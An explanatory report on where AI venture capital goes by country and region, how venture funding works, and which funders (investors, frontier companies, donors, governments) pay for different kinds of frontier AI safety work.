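# Where AI venture capital goes, and what that means for funding frontier AI safety work

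## What is venture capital, and who else pays for AI safety work?

Venture capital (VC) is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for part ownership. AI companies took 61 percent of the world's venture capital in 2025, or $258.7 billion out of $427.1 billion, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. About three quarters of that money went to companies in the United States. Frontier safety work, a far smaller activity, is research, testing and security work that aims to prevent serious harm from the most capable AI systems, which a handful of "frontier" AI companies train. Venture-backed start-ups do some of this work. The rest is done by the frontier companies and by charities, universities and government institutes, which have no shares to sell.

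### How a venture fund works

Venture firms mostly invest other people's money. A guide for founders from the NYU Entrepreneurial Institute (2025) lists university endowments, pension funds and wealthy individuals as sources. The American trade association NVCA (2026) adds sovereign wealth funds, which invest for states such as Saudi Arabia and Singapore and took part in seven of the ten largest American venture deals of 2025. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, alone held venture investments worth $8.73 billion in January 2026, according to S&P Global's *US, Europe pensions increase venture capital mandates* (2026).

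The fund is legally a limited partnership with a fixed life, typically ten years. The venture firm is the general partner and picks the investments. The pension funds and other backers are limited partners. They promise a sum at the start, pay it in instalments when the firm asks for it, and have no role in day-to-day decisions. The firm charges about 2 percent of the promised sum each year and keeps about 20 percent of the profits above an agreed minimum. On a $100 million fund, the fee is $2 million a year, so up to a fifth of the money can go to salaries and offices over ten years.

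The backers see a return only when the fund sells its shares, usually because a start-up lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. NVCA puts the median wait between a company's first venture round and its listing at 7.85 years in 2025, a record. A fund that invests during its third year and waits that long is more than ten years old when the company lists, and NVCA says that extensions to a fund's life, once exceptional, are now routine.

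Most of the start-ups in a fund fail or return little. In Enterprising Investor's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), Scott Shane, who teaches entrepreneurship at Case Western Reserve University and manages a venture fund, describes a model portfolio of 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, twenty-five return 1.8 times the money, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. Those payouts add up to $217 million, although Shane gives the total as $260 million. The best five companies bring in $122 million. The other ninety-five bring in $95 million, exactly what they cost, so a fund made up only of them would lose money after fees.

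Shane instead concludes from the model that investors gain more by putting extra effort into paying lower prices and avoiding obvious failures than into looking for huge winners. On Shane's figures, a 10 percent better chance of a 50-fold winner raises the pre-tax return by only about 2 percent, but the portfolio still earns nothing without its few big winners.

A sound business can be a poor venture investment. Rohit Mittal, a founder and investor quoted by NVCA, says many companies raise $3–4 million, build a real product, reach $300,000–500,000 in yearly revenue and then find that their investors have lost interest. "These aren't bad businesses, they're just wrong cap tables," he says (a cap table lists who owns what share of a company). A safety firm with a dozen loyal customers could easily end up in the same position.

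### One start-up, from seed to late stage

Suppose two researchers start Ashgrove, a fictional company whose software tests how AI agents behave before businesses use them. In its seed round, investors value the company at $20.5 million before their investment and put in $4.5 million. The company is then worth $25 million on paper, and the investors own 18 percent of it (4.5/25). In each later round, investors buy shares at a new price, and everyone else's percentage shrinks.

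The amounts below are close to the medians in *Carta Data LinkedIn* (Walker, 2026), which are based on over 1,000 recent rounds by software companies, with some rounding so that the percentages come out even. (Carta makes software that start-ups use to record their ownership.) The last column shows the median stake that real founding teams held the day after each round, from *Only 1 in 5 Founding Teams Own 50 Percent After Series A* (Walker, 2025), which used data on more than 3,500 American start-ups.

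| Round | What the money pays for | Raised | Value after round | Share sold | Left to Ashgrove's founders and staff | Real founders' median stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | First product, engineers and customers | $4.5m | $25m | 18% | 82% | 55.1% |
| Series A | Growth once the product has some demand | $14.4m | $80m | 18% | 67% | 36.6% |
| Series B | Hiring, new countries, new products | $24m | $200m | 12% | 59% | 23.5% |
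| Series C | More of the same, on a larger scale | $39m | $390m | 10% | 53% | 17.5% |
| Series D | Growth towards a listing or a sale | $64m | $800m | 8% | 49% | 10.9% |

Real founders end up owning much less than Ashgrove's column suggests, partly because employees also get shares, and partly because many founders have taken money before the seed round under agreements that later turn into shares. AI founders keep somewhat more than others, with a median stake after Series B of 27.3 percent, against 21.8 percent elsewhere, according to Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026).

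If the seed investors put in nothing more, their 18 percent stake shrinks to about 10.8 percent by Series D. That stake is worth $86 million, or 19 times their money, which makes Ashgrove one of the four 18-fold successes in Shane's portfolio. To be the single 50-fold winner, it would have to sell for about $2.1 billion. If it had found a small, steady market after the seed round and sold for $30 million, the investors would have received $5.4 million, a gain of a fifth after years of waiting. Venture investors normally hold preferred shares, which give them some protection in a bad sale by entitling them to their original money before anyone else is paid. In a $10 million sale after the seed round, they would get the first $4.5 million, and the founders and staff would divide the rest.

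The OECD classes money from individual "angel" investors, seed rounds and Series A as early-stage, and everything from Series B onwards as late-stage, though other compilers divide the stages differently. Early-stage deals made up about three quarters of all AI venture deals in 2025 but only about a quarter of the money. Mega deals, single investments of more than $100 million, accounted for 73 percent of the money. Ashgrove never receives an investment that large, even though it raises $146 million in total and reaches a valuation that few safety firms could hope for.

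### Four kinds of frontier safety work

Ashgrove has something to sell. How far that holds for safety work in general depends on the kind.

Testing for dangerous abilities, called evaluation, means giving a model tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol, and recording how far it gets. The few paying customers are governments and the frontier AI companies, which want to know what their models can do before releasing them. Much of the output is free. For example, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a $63,000 grant that supported Eval Cards, a public dashboard where officials and researchers can compare test results across models.

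Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that go with a particular concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. Anyone can read and use the published methods, but a company can sell tools built on them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $150 million from investors in a 2026 Series B round, according to *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, a page from New Market Pitch, which sells market research.

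Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. In a typical experiment, they train a bad habit into a model and then test whether a proposed method removes the habit or only hides it. Of the four kinds of safety work, this is probably the hardest to sell, because every developer can apply a finding once it is public. The only likely buyers are the few companies that train such models, and they employ their own alignment researchers.

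AI security has the widest market. It includes protecting a trained model's files from theft and stopping outsiders from tricking an AI assistant into leaking data or taking harmful actions. Any business that uses AI may need the second kind of protection. New Market Pitch lists a $58 million funding round in 2026 for WitnessAI, which sells to such businesses. But much of what these businesses buy protects ordinary office systems, and it is frontier safety work only where it relates to serious harm from the most capable models.

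A training method that anyone may copy can benefit the world greatly without earning shareholders anything, because they have no way to charge for it. This is an old problem in economics, and it means that someone who doesn't need to charge for the method has to fund it.

### The four payers and what they want

Investors want shares that will be worth more later, and some also want technology, jobs or strategic position. NVCA lists these among the motives of "non-traditional" investors, such as corporations, sovereign wealth funds and hedge funds. These investors took part in about 30 percent of American venture deals in 2025, and those deals accounted for 83 percent of the money invested.

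Frontier AI companies pay for safety work mainly by employing their own safety teams. They want models that customers and regulators will accept, and findings they can use immediately. Venture capital partly funds several of these companies, including Anthropic, so it also indirectly funds some of their in-house safety work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also join private donors in funding independent research and outside testing of frontier models through the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

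Donors want to reduce the risk of catastrophe. They usually give grants, which fund a stated purpose and involve no repayment or ownership share. The largest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) records that Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit AI companies, but by default gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. Its call for people to start new safety organisations offers $200,000 to $2 million before the seed stage, $2–20 million at seed and $20 million to more than $200 million for expansion. The total Ashgrove raised in five rounds falls within that last range. Coefficient screens out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

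Governments want to protect the public and to know what a model can do without relying on its developer's claims. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, as Founders Pledge notes. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and philanthropic donors have contributed to it, so three of the four payers support the same grants. Research groups also combine money from different funders. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025, with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among its main backers, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

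### Which country a deal counts for

Investment datasets generally assign a deal to the country where the company has its headquarters. NCSES's official American series, *Firms headquartered in the United States receiving venture capital investment* (2024), has this rule in its title. If Ashgrove had its head office in San Francisco and twenty of its thirty staff in Montevideo, its $14.4 million Series A would count entirely toward the American total, not Uruguay's. If the founders had instead registered the head office in Montevideo and hired in San Francisco, the same work would appear in the data as a small surge in Uruguayan investment.

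The OECD separately counts investment by the investors' countries, splitting each deal equally among the countries involved. If an American fund put $10 million into that Series A and a British fund $4.4 million, the OECD would credit each country with $7.2 million.

National totals for AI venture capital are a fair guide to where venture-backed companies are based. They are a weaker guide to where researchers work, and they leave out salaries paid from grants or government budgets. A country could therefore have almost no AI venture capital and still have a well-funded safety team.

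## How much AI investment goes to each country?

Companies headquartered in the United States received between 75 and 85 percent of the money invested in AI start-ups in 2025. Several organisations publish worldwide totals. The highest exceeds the lowest by more than $100 billion, but the organisations agree fairly well on the American share. They agree much less on some smaller countries, and one total for the United Kingdom is more than twice another.

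### Three counts for 2025

The OECD total of $258.7 billion is based on data from Preqin, a British firm that analyses private capital markets. The OECD identifies AI companies by combining Preqin's industry labels with an automated keyword search of company descriptions.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives a larger total of $344.7 billion. It uses a database from Quid and counts venture capital, private equity and other private financing of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The total excludes takeovers, minority stakes and stock-market listings, which would bring it to $581.7 billion.

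WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Megadeals Fuel Venture Capital Rebound* (2025) uses data up to 30 September from PitchBook, an American data company. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, groups countries into regions, so its US figure includes Canada.

| | OECD | Stanford HAI | WIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Preqin | Quid | PitchBook |
| What it counts | Venture capital | Venture capital and other private financing | Venture capital |
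| Period | All of 2025, as recorded in early January 2026 | All of 2025 | January to September 2025 |
| World | $258.7bn | $344.7bn | About $190bn (sum of the three regions below) |
| United States | $194bn (75%) | $285.9bn (83%) | $162bn (about 85%), with Canada |
| Europe | $15.8bn (EU only) | $20.9bn (with the UK) | $19bn |
| United Kingdom | $13.8bn | $5.9bn | No separate figure |
| China | $13.9bn | $12.4bn | $9bn (all of Asia) |

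Two other data companies give American shares in the same range. Crunchbase counted $211 billion worldwide and $166 billion, or 79 percent, in the United States, according to TechBriefly (2026). CB Insights put the American share at 85 percent for the first nine months, according to Foley & Lardner's *What's new in venture capital* (2025). The share is safer to quote than the dollar amount, because it varies by only about ten percentage points between estimates, while the full-year amounts for the United States range from $166 billion to $286 billion.

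All of these totals will change. The OECD warns that Preqin often adds deals late, especially small ones, so a count made in early January probably misses some of the previous year's seed rounds. Breakdowns by type of AI are even harder to compare. Stanford HAI attributes $170.9 billion to generative AI companies, whose models produce text, images or code. The OECD's figure is $35.3 billion, partly because it classifies Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, which all develop such models, under "IT infrastructure and hosting".

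Concentration on this scale is fairly new. According to WIPO, companies in the United States and Canada received about 48 percent of the world's venture capital across all industries between 2020 and 2023. Their share rose to 57 percent in 2024 and nearly 70 percent in 2025, with most of the gain coming from Asia's share. In Stanford HAI's data, private AI investment grew between 2024 and 2025 by 160 percent in the United States, 32 percent in China and 7 percent in Europe. More than a third of the private money that American AI companies have raised since 2013 came in 2025.

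### Why the British totals differ

The OECD puts investment in British AI companies at $13.8 billion, and Stanford HAI puts it at $5.9 billion. Stanford HAI includes more kinds of financing, so its figure should, if anything, be higher.

A general difference in method would presumably affect the totals for other countries too, but those are mostly similar. The two organisations' totals for China are $13.9 billion and $12.4 billion. Subtracting the United Kingdom from Stanford HAI's European total leaves $15.0 billion, close to the OECD's $15.8 billion for the EU, even though "Europe" also includes countries such as Switzerland.

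A few large deals are a better explanation. According to the OECD, three deals worth a combined $6.7 billion made up about half of the British total. Without them, the OECD figure would be $7.1 billion, close to Stanford HAI's. Quid may not count the three companies as AI companies, may date the deals to another year, or may place the companies' headquarters in another country. This is a guess, because the OECD doesn't name the deals, but I know of no other explanation that fits the Chinese and European figures as well.

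Single deals matter this much in any mid-sized market. Ashgrove, the fictional testing company, raised $146 million over five rounds. If it had raised all of that in one year, it would have added 15 percent to Stanford HAI's total for Sweden if it were based in Stockholm, but 0.05 percent to the American total if it were based in San Francisco. So a mid-sized country's total for one year is a poor guide to how easily a small company there can raise money.

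### What the Chinese totals leave out

Much of the public money for Chinese AI companies comes through government guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn a return and advance its industrial priorities. Stanford HAI's private investment figures don't include these funds, but it cites an estimate that they invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. Private investors put $131.8 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2013 and 2025.

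The $184 billion averages about $7.7 billion a year over those 24 years. Adding that to the $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025 gives China roughly $20 billion, and the American total is still 14 times as large. China's state investment in 2025 may have been much higher than that average, because in March the country announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. But even if the fund had spent everything on AI by December, which no fund of this kind would do, China's total would have been only about half the American one. The undercount is a serious problem when comparing China with Britain or France, but the United States would rank first even without it.

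None of the three counts includes what established companies spend on AI from their own revenue. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital spending in the EU may have reached €294 billion in 2023, more than twice the venture capital that AI firms raised worldwide that year.

### How much depends on a few deals

The median AI venture deal in 2025 was worth $5 million and the average $35.8 million, according to the OECD. Very large deals pull up the average. Stanford HAI counts 5,505 private investments in AI companies that year, of which 344 (6 percent) exceeded $100 million and 28 exceeded $1 billion. The OECD finds that deals above $1 billion made up almost half of the money invested.

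The United States would still lead by a wide margin without the largest deals. The five largest in the OECD's data total nearly $63 billion. If all five went to American companies, removing them would lower the American share from 75 percent to 67 percent, or $131 billion of a world total of $195.7 billion.

The OECD doesn't name the five, but the largest rounds reported that year all went to American companies. OpenAI raised $40 billion and Anthropic $13 billion, according to Stanford HAI. WIPO lists $10 billion for xAI, and CryptoRank (2025) reports $6.2 billion for Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus. Those four rounds total $69.2 billion, more than the OECD's figure for five, so Preqin must have left out at least one of them or recorded a smaller amount.

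OpenAI's is the most likely. *Venture Monitor Q2 2026*, by PitchBook analysts Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), points out that investors often pay for very large rounds in instalments or count money they had promised earlier. Its example is Anthropic's $65 billion round in 2026, which included $15 billion of earlier commitments. Differences in how data companies record such rounds probably also account for part of the $92 billion gap between the OECD's and Stanford HAI's totals for the United States.

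Few deals outside the United States came close to the top five in size. Mistral, the French model developer, raised about $1.5 billion in WIPO's data, and the three big British deals totaled $6.7 billion. If one of the top five was actually a $6 billion deal in another country, the American share without the five would be 70 percent. Either way, the United States would have about two thirds of the money.

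### Companies and people

A safety start-up looking for its first few million dollars has little in common with OpenAI, so the number of companies that raise money may be a better guide to its chances than the amount raised. Stanford HAI counts 3,499 newly funded AI companies in 2025. The last column below shows each country's private AI investment per person, using rounded populations of 342 million for the United States, 10 million for Israel, 28 million for Australia, 69 million for the United Kingdom and 1.4 billion for China.

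| Country | Private AI investment | Share of world money | Newly funded companies | Share of world companies | Investment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9bn | 83% | 1,953 | 56% | $840 |
| Israel | $3.6bn | 1.0% | 64 | 1.8% | $360 |
| Australia | $2.5bn | 0.7% | 38 | 1.1% | $90 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9bn | 1.7% | 172 | 4.9% | $85 |
| China | $12.4bn | 3.6% | 161 | 4.6% | $9 |

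The United States had 56 percent of the newly funded companies and 83 percent of the money. The United Kingdom had slightly more newly funded companies than China but less than half the investment. India had 108 of the companies, or 3 percent, and about 1 percent of the money. Countries outside the top fifteen by number of newly funded companies had 479 of them, about one in seven. Countries outside the top fifteen by investment received only $8.8 billion, or 2.6 percent of the total.

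The two columns don't describe the same companies, because the money also includes later rounds for companies that investors first backed years ago, so dividing one by the other would not give the size of a typical first round. But counts of deals show the same pattern. In the CB Insights data, the United States had 85 percent of AI funding and 53 percent of AI deals. In the OECD's data, the United States and China together had about 55 percent of deals.

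Israel's AI companies raised four times as much per resident as those in Australia or the United Kingdom, but less than half as much as those in the United States. Israel's total is small enough that one or two large funding rounds could change it substantially, so its rank matters more than the exact figure.

### Where the investors are

Totals by headquarters hide how much of the American money comes from abroad. The OECD also traces AI venture capital back to the investors' countries:

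| | Received by AI companies, 2025 | Supplied by investors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194bn | $124bn |
| EU | $15.8bn | $14.5bn |
| China | $13.9bn | $17.2bn |
| United Kingdom | $13.8bn | $20.7bn |
| Other countries | About $21bn | About $46bn |
| Investor's country unknown | – | About $36bn |

American investors supplied 56 percent of the money with a known origin, while American companies received 75 percent of the total. Even if all $36 billion of unknown origin also came from American investors, they would have supplied $160 billion, so at least $34 billion of what American AI companies raised must have come from other countries.

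The foreign contribution is hard to measure. The OECD splits each deal equally between the investors' countries. Large American rounds attract investors from many countries, so this method probably understates how much American investors contribute. Tax rules also distort the figures. For example, about 2 percent of the money appears to come from the Cayman Islands.

With those reservations, British investors seem to put more into AI companies than British AI companies receive. A British safety company that struggles to raise money therefore has AI investors in its own country, but it competes with American companies for their money.

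Within the United States, venture fundraising is concentrated by region and by firm. Over the past decade, Bay Area firms raised half of the money that pension funds and other backers committed to American venture funds, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025). PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) reports that five venture firms raised 73 percent of new commitments in the first quarter of 2026.

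### The first nine months of 2026

Investment has since grown. Start-ups in all industries raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $440 billion in all of 2025, according to Crunchbase data (Riley, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, 2026). They raised another $159 billion in the third quarter, of which $102 billion, or 64 percent, went to AI companies (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026). The total for the first nine months of 2026 was about $669 billion.

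The accounting firm KPMG reports a higher figure. KPMG (2026) counted $560.4 billion in the first half, and the firm counted another $170.9 billion in the third quarter. The total, $731 billion, is close to the highest full-year total KPMG has recorded, $750.9 billion in 2021.

*Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a third total, $698 billion, of which the United States accounted for $515.8 billion, or 74 percent. AI companies received 82.7 percent of the American money, about $427 billion, which is twice the $209 billion that PitchBook recorded for American AI companies in all of 2025.

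OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the growth. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic raised $95 billion in two rounds, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California’s Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026). Together they took 43 percent of all the venture capital Crunchbase counted in the first half of the year. The American share of that total was 83 percent in the first quarter and about two thirds in the second, when DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot AI in China and Ineffable Intelligence in Britain also raised rounds of at least $1 billion. Europe then had its best funding quarter in four years, according to Dina's *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years* (October 2026).

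Giant rounds therefore affect the American share much more in 2026 than they did in 2025. In the first half of the year, American companies took about 76 percent of Crunchbase's total. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, they would have taken 59 percent. Rounds of $1 billion or more made up 60 percent of funding worldwide and 73 percent in the United States, according to Pipeline Road's *Billion-Dollar Rounds Claim 60% of Global Startup Funding in H1 2026* (2026). Excluding all of these rounds leaves American companies with about $105 billion out of roughly $204 billion, or just over half. These figures cover all industries, and AI alone may be more concentrated, but this share is close to the American share of newly funded AI companies in 2025.

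In the United States, smaller deals have raised money at about the same yearly pace since 2024, even as giant deals have taken a larger share of the total. In PitchBook's data, deals under $100 million fell from 43.8 percent of venture money in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025 and 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026. In dollars, they came to about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first six months of 2026. A safety start-up raising $5 million is not obviously worse off because OpenAI raised $122 billion, although it may have to compete with better-funded companies for staff and chips.

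### The Bay Area's share

Most American AI investment goes to the San Francisco Bay Area. AI companies there raised $126 billion in 2025, according to Crunchbase figures in TechBriefly. That was 60 percent of the world total and 76 percent of the American total, from only 22 percent of the world's deals. A review by the consulting firm BCG, cited in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), put the region's share of North American AI venture funding at over 70 percent.

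AI companies in the Bay Area, which has roughly eight million people, raised nearly $16,000 per resident. Israel, with about two million more people, raised $360 per resident by Stanford HAI's count. The per-resident gap between Israel and the United States as a whole is much smaller than the gap between Israel and the Bay Area, where most American AI investment goes.

The region's lead also depends on its largest companies. According to Stanford and colleagues, Bay Area companies in all industries raised $98.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 69 percent of American venture capital. Anthropic's round made up $65 billion of that. Without it, the Bay Area's share would have been 43 percent, still far ahead of New York, which came second with $11.7 billion.

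American funding for young companies is less concentrated in a few cities than funding for mature ones. In the same data, companies in the Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston received 60 percent of the money at the seed stage and before, compared with 97 percent in the "venture growth" category, which covers the most mature start-ups.

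## Why does AI investment cluster, and why is Israel a hub?

Venture investors tend to fund companies near their own offices, and those companies supply staff, founders and money for the next ones. Economists have tested parts of this explanation carefully, mostly with American data from before the AI boom. The newest part, the huge cost of training frontier models, helps explain why the Bay Area's share of investment is so extreme, but it explains less about why a hub formed there in the first place. Israel is a useful check on these ideas because it became a hub about 7,400 miles from San Francisco.

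### Finding companies through people nearby

A start-up with six employees does not publish accounts or attract analyst coverage the way a company listed on a stock exchange does. Investors therefore mostly hear about it from people they know and trust, and people are more likely to know those who live near them.

Sorenson and Stuart (2001), in *Syndication Networks and the Spatial Distribution of Venture Capital Investments*, measured how much this matters. They took 40,203 investments that 1,025 American venture firms made between 1986 and 1998. For each one, they paired the same firm with a company that it didn't fund but a different investor did in the same quarter. Every company in the comparison had found a backer, so the results don't simply reflect weak companies in remote places.

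Venture firms invested in companies 10 miles away at twice the rate of companies 100 miles away. In the model, which uses the logarithm of distance, the rate roughly halves again between 100 and 1,000 miles. Distance deterred investors even more when the company was at the seed or start-up stage, when they have little to judge except the founders. Firms were also less likely to invest in unfamiliar industries. A firm whose past investments were all in a company's industry was nearly six times as likely to fund it as a firm that had never invested in that industry.

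Co-investors can help venture firms invest in distant companies. The average company in Sorenson and Stuart's data had 5.3 venture investors. Firms were more willing to join a distant deal if they had previously invested alongside another of its investors, especially one close to the company who could monitor it. Older and more experienced firms also invested farther away, but this pattern disappeared once Sorenson and Stuart accounted for each firm's connections.

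There is good evidence that AI investment clusters, but weaker evidence about why. Many venture firms presumably open offices where they already expect to find companies, and two firms that keep investing together may just like the same kind of start-up.

The same relationships can keep outsiders away. *Networking as a Barrier to Entry*, by Hochberg and colleagues, compared local venture markets and found that fewer outside investors entered where the established investors had closer ties with one another. An increase of one standard deviation in those ties cut entry by about a third. Outsiders who already knew a local investor could get in, although the other locals sometimes excluded that investor from later deals in response. Local investors also paid lower prices where fewer outsiders entered, which is bad for founders.

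Sorenson and Stuart conclude that co-investment links places that already have venture firms but does little for places without them. For a start-up outside the hubs, having no local investor may therefore be a bigger problem than being far from San Francisco.

### Whether visits make companies better

Investors also supervise companies after investing. They sit on boards, help hire managers and decide whether to put in more money. If this supervision improves companies and is easier to do nearby, investors have a good reason to invest locally. It is hard to tell whether it does improve them, because successful investors may just be good at picking companies that would have done well anyway.

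*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) avoided this problem by looking at new airline routes. Suppose a Boston firm has already invested in a Denver company, and an airline then opens a direct flight between the two cities. The flight makes visits easier without changing which company the investor chose. If the company then does better than similar companies without a new route, the visits are a likely reason.

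The data cover 22,986 American companies and 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. New routes shortened the round trip by an average of 126 minutes for 1,131 pairs of investor and company. After a new route opened, companies produced 3.1 percent more patents and received 5.8 percent more citations per patent. The probability of a stock-market listing rose by 1.0 percent, and the probability of any successful exit, whether by listing or sale, rose by 1.4 percent.

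A booming city might attract both airlines and good start-ups, so the study controlled for each year's conditions in the investor's city and in the company's. The results also held for routes that opened because two airlines merged or an airline opened a new hub, events that have little to do with any particular start-up. The effect came mainly from lead investors, who do most of the supervising. In a survey of 306 venture investors, almost 90 percent agreed that they would visit a company more often if there were a direct flight.

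This is the strongest causal evidence on venture geography, but the effects are small. A 3 percent rise in patents can't explain why Bay Area companies took about three quarters of American AI investment in 2025. The study also looks at investments that investors had already decided to make at a distance. Such investments were not unusual, since about 40 percent of companies were more than 500 miles from their lead investor. Supervision gives investors a modest reason to prefer nearby companies, and other factors must explain the rest of the clustering.

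### Higher returns in the hubs

Investors may also go where returns have been high. *Buy local?* (Chen, Gompers and colleagues, 2010) found that venture firms open offices in regions where venture-backed companies have done well. Firms based in San Francisco, Boston and New York outperformed others at every stage of investment. Surprisingly, this was because of their investments away from their own offices.

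A likely explanation is that investors are pickier about distant companies. If they fund a company two hours' flight away only when it looks much better than a local one, the distant companies they fund will be better on average. This would also mean that some distant companies good enough to raise money in San Francisco don't raise any. The same study found, as Bernstein and colleagues note, that investors were more likely to fund a company in a distant region if they were already visiting another one there. Once an investor has paid for the flight, a second meeting costs little, so one successful company can make it easier for its neighbours to raise money.

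Kyle Stanford, a PitchBook analyst, gives more recent figures in *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions* (2026). They are annualised returns on investments made since 2009, and they include only investments that investors have cashed in or lost.

| Region | Seed return | Series C return | Seed investments that failed | Companies that raised a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 31.2% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 66.0% |
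| New York | 39.6% | 12.7% | 33.9% | 59.1% |
| New England | 22.4% | 15.7% | 39.6% | 69.0% |
| Rest of the West Coast | 14.4% | 8.6% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| Great Lakes | 14.5% | 23.5% | 37.3% | Not given |
| South | 0.7% | 19.3% | 28.4% | 56.5% |

Seed investors have done far better in the Bay Area and New York than almost anywhere else, even though they pay more there. In 2025, the median seed valuation was 34.5 percent higher in the Bay Area than in the rest of the country. The South had the lowest seed failure rate but almost no seed return, as one would expect if a few huge successes produce most of the profit. The Bay Area had 26 of the 50 largest American exits of the past decade. By Series C, however, investors did better in the Great Lakes and the South than in the Bay Area or New York.

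As Stanford points out, some of these returns may come from the money itself, so they don't prove that the Bay Area makes companies better. A company surrounded by investors has more chances to raise another round, which gives it longer to find customers or a buyer. Investors in large hubs may also ask or require a promising company to move its headquarters closer to them. If a company starts in Ohio, moves to San Francisco after its Series A and then sells for $5 billion, the whole sale will count as a Bay Area success in a database that records its latest address.

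### Staff and founders who stay

Skilled people often change employers without changing cities, so a start-up in a hub can hire an experienced engineer from a nearby company. The engineer can take the risk because other employers are nearby if the start-up fails. Sorenson and Stuart give the older example of Fairchild Semiconductor. Dozens of Silicon Valley chip companies, including Intel, trace their origins to people who left Fairchild and then hired former colleagues.

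The AI industry has repeated the pattern. Former OpenAI staff helped found Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* lists all three, along with OpenAI, among the companies that raised the Bay Area's largest rounds that year.

California law probably helps, because its courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. But North Dakota has had a similar rule for more than a century and has no comparable tech hub. At most, the law speeds up movement between companies that are already there.

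Money circulates in the same way. When OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman were among those who pledged funds. All three had earlier made money from PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002. People who have sold a company know how to judge another one, and they bring investors new leads. According to Sorenson and Stuart, an investor's main sources of referrals include founders it has previously financed.

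The evidence for both ideas is mostly family trees like these. The links they show are real, but people draw such trees for regions that succeeded, and we can't use them to estimate how much investment the Bay Area would have attracted if its engineers had stayed in their jobs.

### What frontier training adds

OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion in venture capital by the end of June 2026 and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). Venture firms could not supply sums like these alone. Stanford reports that two firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital, closed $25 billion of new funds early in 2026, equal to 37.8 percent of what all venture firms raised in 2025, which implies a 2025 total of about $66 billion. Anthropic's largest round of 2026 was almost as big as that total, at $65 billion.

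The rest has to come from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and other very large investors. Distance should matter less to them than to a seed investor, since a state fund in Abu Dhabi is far from every AI company it might back. They invest in San Francisco because OpenAI and Anthropic are there. The cost of training increases the region's existing advantage, and it is hard for other places to catch up because there are so few investors of this size.

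The AI Economy reports that Bay Area AI companies raised $126 billion in 2025, of which $113 billion went to 92 companies in rounds of $100 million or more. The remaining $13 billion was still more than three times what all of Israel's AI companies raised.

The Bay Area appears to attract about half of AI investment even without the very largest rounds. SaaStr's *The Bay Area Now Takes 51% of Every AI Venture Dollar* (2026) uses Carta data on $124 billion of investment between July 2025 and June 2026, and puts the region's share of AI money at 51.5 percent. The data almost certainly exclude OpenAI's March round, which alone was worth $122 billion. Start-ups are more evenly spread than money, and MUFG describes the American AI scene as increasingly national when measured by number of start-ups.

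Large funds have also become more important to ordinary start-ups. According to PitchBook, funds of $500 million or more now hold 58.7 percent of the money that American venture firms have raised but not yet invested, up from 39.9 percent a decade ago. Partners at a fund that size have little reason to spend time on a $4.5 million round in a city they never visit.

### What remote work changed

Venture firms invested in more distant companies after they suddenly had to do without visits in 2020. In *The Death of Distance?*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2022) followed 4,086 firms in 49 countries through 76,527 investments within the firms' own countries. Compared with their deals in 2017, the same firms invested in companies 11.4 percent (about 123 kilometres) farther away in 2020 and 29.7 percent (about 320 kilometres) farther away in 2021. This suggests that meeting in person was not essential,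 since investors who depended on it should have retreated to companies they already knew or could drive to.

The change was larger for smaller deals, in cities with better internet, and in industries where outsiders can judge a company more easily. This fits the idea that video calls replaced some of the visits. *Invest Local or Remote?*, the published version of the study, reports that the effect continued after economies reopened.

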